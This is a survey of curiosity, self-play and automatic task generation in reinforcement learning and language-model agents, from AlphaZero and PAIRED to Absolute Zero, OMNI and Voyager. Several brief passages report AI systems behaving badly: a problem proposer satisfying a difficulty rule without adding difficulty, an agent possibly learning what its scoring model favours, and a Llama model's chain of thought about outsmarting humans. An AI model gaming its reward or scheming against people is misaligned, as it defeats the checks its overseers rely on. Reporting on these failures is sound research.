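Byrnes compares evolution to an outer loop that searched over brain designs and reward functions together. If people ran such a search to build a machine with human-level abilities, he would strongly expect the resulting reward function to include a curiosity term. But he predicts that they will instead write the reward function by hand. He thinks they will find that the machine doesn't become capable without a curiosity drive and will add one, even though it would make the machine harder to align with human interests.

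One of his reasons is that programmers already use curiosity terms, for example on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and that these terms are fairly simple to write. He also thinks animals much simpler than humans have an innate curiosity drive, which suggests that it is widely useful.

The evidence from games supports the weaker prediction that designers will probably add a curiosity term when it improves results. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' tests on 60 Atari games, such terms hurt about as often as they helped, and DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without one. Designers would also have to choose which intrinsic reward to use. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the existing ones have characteristic weaknesses, although some may compensate for each other's.

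Byrnes limits the claim to early training. Sorg notes that a designer might reward a chess program for capturing the opponent's queen, because wins alone give it too little feedback. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, did not need a built-in drive to protect its own queen, because it could learn from experience when losing it was bad. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine could similarly understand why information is useful, and that its designers might then be able to turn off the curiosity reward without making it less capable. Doing so would not necessarily remove habits or goals the machine had already acquired from the reward.

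## Self-play and generated tasks in place of curiosity

In self-play, a learner competes against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. AlphaZero, which needed no drive to protect its queen, also needed no curiosity to find suitable problems, because its opponent supplied them.

A chess beginner who loses every game against a grandmaster and wins every game against a small child can't tell from the results which of her moves were good. Against an equal opponent she wins about half the time, and small improvements in her play start to affect the results. If p is her probability of winning, the variance of a win-or-lose result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This variance is a rough measure of how much a reinforcement learner can learn from a game, because the learner improves by comparing results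 that differ. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so p stays near 0.5.

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the first program to show that one architecture could be both general and strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions per second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined 70 million. Its strength therefore came from what it had learned about positions rather than from fast search. Its reward was the result of the game, which is extrinsic.

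Self-play can keep producing new skills only if the game has more skills to learn, so an equal opponent does not guarantee endless progress. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will draw every game and have nothing left to learn. Two players of rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same strategies forever, each switching to whatever beats the other's last one.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used self-play to train agents at hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, hiders earned 1 point per step if the seekers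 saw none of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while seekers earned the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but no reward depended on using boxes or ramps.

| Games played (millions) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 | Seekers | Use ramps to jump into the shelters |
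| 110 | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 380 | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Each strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the competition worked as an automatic curriculum, a procedure that picks or generates training tasks to suit the learner's current ability. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders locked the ramps. Agents could ride on boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it could move itself and the box together.

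They also trained agents on exploration bonuses in the same world, without the game. Agents with a count bonus moved the boxes most when the program counted only the boxes' positions. When it also counted rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because they had many easier ways to reach an unfamiliar state. RND, the bonus that Burda and colleagues introduced, did slightly better than counting when the agents observed everything. Baker and colleagues conclude that count bonuses require a designer to identify the interesting features of a complex world, whereas self-play does not.

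This criticism of count bonuses is fair, but self-play also needed someone to choose a game in which boxes and ramps were useful. Fewer of the strategies appeared when there was less random variation between games. The comparison also measured how far agents and objects moved, which is only a rough sign of skill.

The transfer tests were less favourable to self-play. Baker and colleagues gave hide-and-seek agents five new tasks and compared them with agents trained on a count bonus and agents starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the count-bonus agents at keeping track of boxes that had gone out of sight. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though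 they had spent millions of games building shelters.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. They also acknowledge that there are probably no further strategies to find in this world. Hide-and-seek is strong evidence that competition can lead agents through a series of unplanned skills without any intrinsic reward, but weaker evidence that the series could go on indefinitely or produce generally useful skills.

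### Alice and Bob

An opponent creates problems only as a by-product of trying to win. A task generator creates them on purpose. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) divided a single agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing something, such as walking to a door and opening it. Bob must then undo what she did or, if the program resets the world, repeat it. Their rewards are

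R_Bob = −γ · t_Bob and R_Alice = γ · max(0, t_Bob − t_Alice),

where t_Alice and t_Bob are the numbers of steps they take, and γ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_Bob is all the time that Alice left him. With γ = 1 and a limit of 30 steps for both together, Alice's reward works out as follows.

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finishes in 5 steps | 0 |
| 5 | Finishes in 12 steps | 7 |
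| 5 | Fails after 25 steps | 20 |
| 12 | Fails after 18 steps | 6 |

Alice therefore does best by finding the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do. If the world resets before Bob's turn, every task she sets is also possible, because she has just done it herself.

In a corridor with 25 positions, Bob learned to reach any target about as well as an agent with a count bonus. When Alice moved at random instead of learning, her tasks helped Bob at first but later held him back because they never included long walks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a finite, deterministic world, if neither policy can improve against the other, Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. The curriculum then ends because Alice can no longer earn any reward.

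The rewards are intrinsic, as the paper's title implies, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that these rewards do not measure novelty. Alice will send Bob back to a place he has seen many times if he still has trouble getting there.

### Mazes that one agent can solve and another cannot

Alice can set only tasks that she can do in the existing world. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had a program build new worlds. The obvious reward for such a program would be the learner's failure, but then it could simply wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, uses a second agent to check that the maze has a solution. The maze builder's reward is the regret,

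regret = U(second agent) − U(learner),

where U is an agent's score in the maze. If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0 and so does the builder. If both can easily score 0.9, the builder again gets 0. But if the second agent scores 0.8 and the learner 0.2, the builder gets 0.6. When quick solutions score higher, the builder earns most from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the learner can't.

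As training went on, the mazes became longer and more complicated. Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. On the two hardest, learners trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Learners trained against a builder rewarded when they failed managed 10% and 0%, and those trained on random layouts never succeeded. The builder's reward can still be wrong, because the second agent is also still learning. A maze that is solvable but too hard for both agents has a regret of 0, just like an impossible maze.

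The learner's reward in PAIRED is minus the regret. Since the learner cannot change the second agent's score, this amounts to a reward for reaching the goal, and it gets no reward for curiosity. A successor, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), has no second agent and keeps returning to levels where the learner scores higher than it predicted. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes this prediction error as one way to estimate regret. PLR is fairly close to Schmidhuber's first curious agent, but it uses errors in predicting reward instead of observations, and they determine which levels the learner practises instead of what it does in them.

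### Generating tasks on a large scale

DeepMind applied automatic curricula to a much larger range of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with many possible landscapes and multiplayer games. The training program kept randomly generated tasks if the current agent was neither too good nor hopeless at them. Each generation of agents also learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The resulting agents failed completely at only a small share of the test tasks, according to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). AdA, which trained in a later version of XLand, practised tasks with high estimated regret. In both cases, the agents earned reward by achieving the games' goals.

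*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with people on 30 unfamiliar, hand-designed tasks. Both improved at a similar pace over repeated attempts. Like LaMer, AdA had learned to explore from task rewards alone.

A language model can generate tasks from a much less formal description. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent, plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) had it practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in its training data. One Gemini model looked at the current situation and suggested a task that the agent could probably do. The agent attempted the task, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its scored attempts.

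To measure improvement, the SIMA Team first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At the start, the agent scored above 50, the threshold for success, on fewer than a quarter of them. It eventually did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the scores came from the same model that had supplied the training reward, so the agent may partly have learned what that model scores highly.

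A test of the full system, with generated tasks, is more convincing. With people giving it instructions, the agent got much further through the game after practising, and it built a shelter within an hour. In a separate experiment, practice in simulated cities also improved its scores on most tasks in simulated natural landscapes.

The agent had no intrinsic reward, and the model that set its tasks had no reward at all during practice. But the SIMA Team told the model to focus on skills needed to progress in the game, and gave it the agent's results so that it could find the agent's weak skills. The model also began with extensive human knowledge about games. The SIMA Team say that the agent could keep inventing and learning tasks endlessly, but their experiments were too short to test this.

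### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short computer program p, an input i and an output o. The model must work out whichever is missing: the output from the program and input, a suitable input from the program and output, or the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. For the first two types of problem, training works like this:

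1. The model, acting as proposer, sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program and input.
2. Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The same model, now acting as solver, attempts the problem several times without seeing the missing part.
4. Python checks the answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer.
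5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights using both rewards, and the valid problem joins the store of earlier ones.

If s is the solver's success rate, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

A problem therefore earns 0 if the solver never or always solves it, and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if the solver succeeds a quarter of the time. Answers that break the required format incur penalties in both roles.

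Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer as maximising the model's learning progress, but the formula measures only current success. Suppose a program scrambles its input with complicated arithmetic and returns one of four values. A solver that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, so the proposer can keep earning a reward of about 0.75 from such programs even if the solver never learns anything. Running each program twice filters out real randomness, but not patterns that are too hard for the model to learn. Schmidhuber found the same weakness in his first curious agent.

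Self-play training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 across nine programming and mathematics tests. The best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 problems from existing collections, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

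The comparison with human data is less clear than it looks, because the two 7-billion-parameter models started from different base models. When Zhao and colleagues used the same general Qwen model as the earlier system, Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. On a Llama model, it gained 3.2 points, while training on existing mathematics problems gained 4.5. The system used no human-written problems, but all of these models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

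Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

| Version of the general 7-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Without earlier problems in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |
| Training only the solver | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

Most of the improvement remained when the proposer received no training. Showing it earlier problems and asking for something different mattered more than training it. Zhao and colleagues tried giving the proposer extra rewards for complicated programs, programs unlike the examples, and surprising inputs and outputs, but none made a significant difference.

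*Absolute Zero* does not present its method as safe to run unsupervised. The Llama version occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

### Plateaus and collapse

Training so far has not produced a model that keeps setting itself new problems indefinitely, though this is possible in principle. The smallest Absolute Zero model stopped improving on problems like those it set itself after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. When Zhao and colleagues started the model's store of problems with some from a programming website, the model did better at first but levelled off at about the same programming score as without them. They also tried to make problems harder by requiring new programs to build on old ones, but the model often wrote a program that just returned the old one's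 result, which satisfied the rule without adding difficulty.

Later systems differ mainly in where they get problems and how they check answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) treats Absolute Zero and several others as versions of one scheme with different rewards for the proposer and solver. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies this scheme to agents that answer questions with a search engine. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which encourages it to write harder ones. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) builds questions from a database of linked facts, which also supplies the answers, and rewards the proposer for questions at the limit of the solver's ability.

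R-Zero trains a question generator and a solver together without a Python program to check the answers. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), R-Zero relies on signals from the model itself, such as how consistent its answers are. The method can therefore be used where no program can check the answer, but it may reward a model for consistently making the same mistake.

Several groups report that systems like these improve quickly and then become unstable or get worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to proposers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable problems after a few rounds. *R-Diverse* attributes it to repetition that the usual measures of variety don't detect. A generator may avoid repeating problems within one batch but return to the same ones in later rounds. It may also change the wording while testing the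 same reasoning skill, for example by replacing apples with oranges in a sum.

These diagnoses come from papers that propose a remedy, so they may make the older methods look somewhat worse than they are. They are still plausible, because rewarding the right difficulty does not guarantee variety. A model could practise one kind of puzzle at ever greater difficulty and earn a high reward throughout. To avoid this, a system has to compare new problems with old ones, as novelty search does with its archive, and measure how they differ in the skills they require rather than in their wording.

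### Has curiosity moved into the task generator?

Whether these systems replace curiosity or only move it depends on what selects the problems and on what it measures.

| System | What selects the problems | The selector's reward or rule | The learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | An equal opponent | Winning | Winning |
| Hide-and-seek | The other team | Winning | Winning |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | Tasks that take Bob longer than her | Finishing quickly |
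| PAIRED | A maze builder | Regret | Reaching the goal |
| AdA | A training program | Estimated regret | Achieving a game's goals |
| SIMA 2 | A Gemini model | Written instructions | Another model's score |
| Absolute Zero | The model as proposer | Problems that are hard but solvable | Correct answers |

AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents come closest to replacing curiosity. Their rewards don't measure novelty, learning or difficulty. The problems stay near the limit of the learner's ability because the opponent is improving too. But this works only in a competition, and only until the players have nothing left to learn from the game.

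In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the proposer's reward is intrinsic, because it depends on the model's own abilities and not on an outside task. The same model proposes and solves the tasks, so it is hard to argue that the reward belongs to something outside the learner. This reward most resembles the competence-based rewards of robots that choose their own goals.

For one type of problem, it even comes close to curiosity in the narrow sense. When the model has to predict a program's output, writing the program is like performing an experiment, and running it in Python gives the result. Like Schmidhuber's first curious agent, the proposer earns a reward for experiments whose results the model often predicts wrongly, except that the proposer earns nothing for results the model never predicts correctly. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's later work, in which one agent invents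 questions for another to answer.

So the reward for posing learnable problems is better described as a drive that has moved than as a replacement for a drive. But the experiments don't show that the drive was necessary. Training only the solver still produced 5.6 of the 7 points that the general model gained. In that version, the proposer still had human-written instructions to be creative and to make problems challenging but not impossible. The system therefore kept choosing suitable problems without a reward for doing so, much as SIMA 2's task setter does. This supports the claim that something must select what to learn next, but it is evidence that the selection doesn't have to come from a reward.

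Where the drive is located also affects what remains of it after training. Bob performs his later tasks without Alice, and a learner trained with PAIRED doesn't need the maze builder once it can solve mazes. In Absolute Zero, the same model proposes and solves problems, so the proposer's reward changes the weights that the solver uses. Those changes remain even if a user stops asking the model for new problems.

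## Learning by prediction from data that people collected

The language models that set problems in SIMA 2 and Absolute Zero started with broad knowledge, which they had acquired mostly through self-supervised prediction. This method trains a model to predict missing or future parts of its data, without labels or rewards. Language models train mostly on text and learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

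### How prediction produces skills

One step of training goes like this:

1. The program shows the model the beginning of a passage, and the model gives each possible next token a probability.
2. The program looks up the token that actually came next and calculates the loss, −log₂ p(token | earlier text).
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make the loss smaller, then moves on.

A language model's training loss has the same formula as the surprise reward for curious agents. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, whereas a surprise-seeking agent acts to increase it. The language model takes no actions and does not choose the data it is trained on next.

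Learning to predict text can produce skills because many passages are hard to predict without them. Suppose a passage contains "17 × 6 =" followed by the answer. A model that has learned only that a number comes next might give 102 a probability of 1/1,000, for a loss of about 10 bits. A model that can multiply might give it 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. Memorising the answer would also work, but not for problems that weren't in the model's training data. Text also contains translations, chess games and computer programs, so reducing the loss can require many different abilities.

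Learning by prediction is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that training must include a curiosity reward, because it uses no reward. The learner doesn't explore, either. But a model can learn only so much from a fixed collection of text, just as a curious agent can learn only so much in a small room. As the model improves, its loss approaches the lowest level an ideal predictor could reach, and from then on it can learn more only if someone supplies new text.

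### Whose curiosity?

An obvious objection is that people did the exploring and selected what was worth learning before training began. A physics textbook reports experiments that someone thought worth doing and leaves out countless measurements that would have taught nobody anything. The same training method would produce no skills if applied to random digits, and very few if applied to video from a camera facing a wall.

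This is a good objection to the idea that prediction makes selection unnecessary. It is less clearly an argument for curiosity, because people also explore to cure diseases or find oil. A model can learn from the results they record, such as a geological survey, regardless of why they explored.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik take the objection further in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They compare language models to writing and libraries, which pass on what people have already discovered. Children also innovate, by acting on the world and seeing what happens. In one test, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but a teapot with a round base would work. The models were good at judging which objects went together, but generally worse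 than children at choosing one that would work. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It also doesn't show that passive training caused the failures.

More recent work partly supports both sides. Absolute Zero and SIMA 2 showed in 2025 that models can learn more than their initial training text taught them, though both systems still depended on what their models had learned from that text. Elmoznino and colleagues wrote in 2026 that sequence models have transformed what can be done with existing data, but that choosing what data to collect remains a significant challenge.

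### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

If the data includes experiments, a model might learn how to experiment as well as what the experiments found. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could become a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments. As they recount, work by Kosoy, Gopnik and others gave some reason for doubt. An agent trained to copy recorded behaviour did poorly at learning about causes, and another passively trained agent did somewhat better only when forced to explore.

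Each of their tasks had five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. In the first phase, the agent had just enough time to change each variable once and see what happened to the rest. In the second, it had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating an expert that experimented on every variable and then took the best action.

D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test the agent had to increase E, and D was the main way to influence it. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E, or relying on correlations. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment once on each of those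 five and ignore the rest, even for combinations of variables it had never seen.

The experiments also show what this kind of learning depends on:

- The agent must be able to experiment during the test. Agents that could only watch the variables did much worse.
- The recorded data must include someone else's experiments, along with their results.
- The training tasks must be varied. With 1,277 different patterns of influence, the agent coped well with new ones. With 428 it did less well, and with 195 it did poorly.
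- Harder tasks may require explanations. In a visual world, the agent had to find out whether an unusual colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It learned much better if it also had to predict explanations of why each experiment had succeeded or failed.

Lampinen and colleagues gave a verbal version of the visual task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever earned a reward. Chinchilla could discover that the third feature was the right one only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, perhaps because the examples then contained too few failed experiments.

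These results weaken the contrast between imitation and innovation, since an agent that copies a method of experimenting can discover facts that nobody has shown it. But the expert tried everything on a short list that the designers supplied, so the agent never had to decide which question was worth asking. Lampinen and colleagues also caution that their causal structures were small and that active learning can be considerably more effective than passive learning.

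### The dark room problem

A language model in training can't make its text easier to predict, but an agent that can act can make what it observes easier to predict. If it acts only to reduce prediction error, it should look for a dark, silent room and stay there. This is the dark room problem, the reverse of the noisy TV problem. The agent would also avoid the coin and the unopened box in the earlier example, because both could surprise it.

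The dark-room problem is a standard objection to active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. The theory holds that living things perceive and act to minimise free energy, a quantity that is never less than surprise. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark reply that what is surprising depends on the creature. An animal that expects to be warm and fed would find starving in a dark room very surprising, so it would leave.

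This explains why a hungry animal leaves the room, but not why a comfortable one would. Montgomery's rats had no unmet bodily needs and still preferred a maze to their nest. Saying that rats also expect to explore comes close to renaming the drive that the theory was supposed to explain.

Later versions of active inference judge plans by their expected free energy. In one common form, the agent chooses the plan π with the lowest value of

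G(π) = −E[log₂ p(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))].

- E is the average over the observations o that the agent expects if it follows the plan.
- p(o) represents the agent's preferences. The more it favours an observation, the higher the probability.
- q(s) is what the agent believes about some hidden facts s beforehand, and q(s | o) is what it would believe after observing o.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the earlier formula for information gain.

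Suppose the agent's preferences give darkness a probability d and divide the rest equally between red and green light. The agent learns nothing by staying in the room, so G = −log₂ d. Its first look into the box gives 1 bit of information, so G = −log₂[(1 − d)/2] − 1, which simplifies to −log₂(1 − d). If d is 1/3, G is 1.58 for the room and 0.58 for the box, so the agent opens the box. If d is 0.8, G is 0.32 for the room and 2.32 for the box, so the agent stays in the dark. The information term lowers G for opening the box, but a strong enough preference for darkness can outweigh it.

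Whether this term amounts to curiosity depends on what s stands for. If s stands for how the environment works, such as the pattern of colours in the box, the term is the information gain reward from earlier with a fixed weight of one. If s stands only for the current state of the world, such as where the agent left its keys, the term covers a narrower interest in working out one's current situation.

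Supporters of active inference can say that the information-seeking term follows from a more basic principle, so nobody had to add a drive. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), arguing that the most natural way to extend free energy to future observations discourages exploration. But even if the derivation works, the resulting agent still seeks information as part of its objective, so active inference offers little support for the idea that an agent could do without curiosity by minimising prediction error. An agent with a task could still leave the room if the task required it.

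### Borrowing human interests

Information gain also counts a bit of information about which drawer holds the spoons the same as a bit about how gravity works. Learning progress has a similar limitation. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that could go on forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. They argue that formulas for what is interesting tend to break down once a program optimises them, and propose asking a language model instead, because it is trained on what people write, including what interests and bores them.

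In its basic form, OMNI chooses among a fixed set of tasks:

1. It measures learning progress on each task as the change in the agent's success rate, counting losses as well as gains, much as CURIOUS does.
2. It takes the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
3. It asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring, given the interesting ones so far. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every task has a label.
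4. It favours tasks with high learning progress, but multiplies the weight of boring ones by 0.001.

The agent earns a reward only for completing its current task. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Crafter with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also tested it in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 possible sequences of instructions, and in a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of tasks. In the kitchen, GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them.

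| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did about as well as a version in which the researchers decided what was interesting. The Crafter result is less impressive because the prompt included examples in which repeating a mastered task was boring, so the language model only had to apply the pattern. A longer version of the paper, *OMNI* (2023), reports that the method also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks in different words. In BabyAI, the average success rate across all tasks was still below 1%.

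The kitchen is a better test of open-ended learning, but the comparison is harder to interpret. The agent that relied on learning progress alone had to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult. OMNI's advantage may therefore have come as much from proposing feasible tasks as from proposing interesting ones.

*OMNI* warns that the language model's judgement could also become unreliable if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rated as interesting. The paper suggests updating the model with further human feedback, which would make the system depend on people's current interests as well as their past ones.

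*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) relied even more heavily on a language model. GPT-4 chooses the agent's tasks in Minecraft and writes the programs that carry them out. The prompt for choosing tasks includes the ultimate goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and an instruction that the next task should not be too hard. It also includes a description of the agent's situation and a list of the tasks the agent has completed or failed.

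GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, runs it in the game and revises it in response to errors. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the program has succeeded, and after four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task. Successful programs go into a library, where later programs can reuse them. GPT-4's weights never change, but what the agent learns remains available beyond the context window because it is stored as code.

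Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the next-best language-model agent in the comparison. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and the other agents never did. Wang and colleagues then gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, in a new world. It succeeded in all 12 trials. Without its library of stored skills, it succeeded in 11 but needed more rounds, so the library mainly saved time.

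Removing other parts of the system had much larger effects. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random sequence, the number of items fell by 93%. A sequence designed by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. Removing the second copy of GPT-4, which checked for success, reduced the number of items by 73%. Without the library, progress tended to level off late in a run.

These tests are strong evidence that something has to choose suitable tasks, but not that it has to be curious. Wang and colleagues say the random sequence failed because some tasks are too hard when attempted out of order. They describe the choice of tasks as driven by curiosity and compare it to novelty search, but Voyager has no reward for novelty or learning, only an instruction in its prompt to seek diverse things. None of the tests removed just that instruction, so they don't show how much it contributed.

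GPT-4 could also draw on what people had written about Minecraft. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes an extension of Voyager, notes that the prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources from wood to diamond. DreamerV3 had followed a similar route because its designers rewarded each item along the way. Voyager's knowledge of the game was imperfect, and it sometimes chose to make a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game. It could find out by trying that this was impossible. In a world that nobody had written about, it would have had to learn much more of what was possible by trial and error, with little advice from people about what to try first.

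## How language-model agents explore and set goals

Voyager sought out diverse things because its developers prompted it to. Many later language-model agents also run experiments, look for information and choose some of their own subgoals, and their developers often call this curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that the word is usually wrong. In their view, current agents explore by trying varied things at random, not by working out what they would learn from each.

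Their argument starts from the fact that a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so the model is a fixed function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A developer can sample from those probabilities more randomly, generate many answers and keep the best, search through a tree of possible steps, or add retrieved documents to the input. All these methods change either the input or how the program samples from the output, so the model would still predict the same thing about the world if given the same input.

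### Five conditions for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious if it met four conditions, and curious in an open-ended way if it also met a fifth:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, not only what it will write itself.
2. Its predictions improve during the current task because of what it observes there. Knowledge from training or from a fixed collection of documents doesn't count.
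3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

They give the example of two agents studying a new material, only one of which is curious. The agent that isn't curious writes down various hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the most informative experiment, revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

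The fourth condition, retention, is debatable. A person with severe amnesia may still want to know the answer to a question, even if they forget it within minutes. Retention matters for open-ended learning, but whether an agent retains what it learns seems to be separate from whether it is curious.

Most well-known systems don't meet all of these conditions. Voyager keeps a library of skills, and a similar system, Reflexion, keeps written reflections on its failures. Neither has a component that checks predictions about the world, so neither can seek out situations where its predictions are likely to improve. The AI Scientist generates research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve evolves programs to raise a score. Both can set subgoals, but people supply the overall problem, so they fail the fifth condition. Amayuelas and colleagues don't dispute that these systems have produced impressive results.

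### Systems with an explicit curiosity signal

Some developers have added a curiosity reward to language models directly. During reinforcement learning, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) gives a model a bonus for responses with high perplexity, meaning responses to which the model assigns low probability. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this measures how unusual the model's writing is, not how much it has learned about its environment, so CDE fails the first condition. They accept that varied responses can be useful, for example by keeping training from settling on a poor solution. For a mathematics problem, where there is little environment to predict beyond whether the answer is correct, variety may be all the designer needs.

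They are more positive about three other systems:

- WorldLLM keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds, and revises them after seeing what happens. It receives no task reward. Rewarding prediction error worked best, while a version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.
- SENSEI trains a world model and sends the agent where that model is most uncertain. What it learns stays in the world model's weights.
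- AutoDiscovery looks for discoveries in existing datasets. A language model gives its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on the data, and the change in belief is the reward for a search through many hypotheses.

WorldLLM's result is consistent with the noisy TV problem, which arises only where there is a lot of noise. AutoDiscovery's reward is close to information gain. If the model's belief in a hypothesis rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the information gain is 0.9 · log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.15 bits. The reward depends on the prior belief, so the model could earn a high reward for discovering something that every expert knew but it had rated unlikely.

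None of the three fully meets the fifth condition. WorldLLM can consider only hypotheses that fit people's description of the environment, and SENSEI's measure of what is interesting is fixed before it starts exploring. AutoDiscovery comes closest because it chooses its own questions, though only about datasets that people supply. These systems show that designers can give language-model agents a working curiosity reward, but not that the agents need one.

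### Three replies

Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that in-context learning already improves a model's predictions during a task. They grant that this could satisfy the first two conditions. But they argue that in-context learning does not make the agent choose informative actions, and that the agent loses what it has learned when the observations leave the context window. They add that no change to the prompt would fix either problem.

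This claim seems too strong for informative actions. A developer can prompt a model to list rival hypotheses, predict the result of each possible experiment and choose the most informative one, though how well the model would do this would need to be tested. LaMer also trained agents to give up some immediate success for information, but they did so to earn task reward later, which Amayuelas and colleagues would not count as curiosity.

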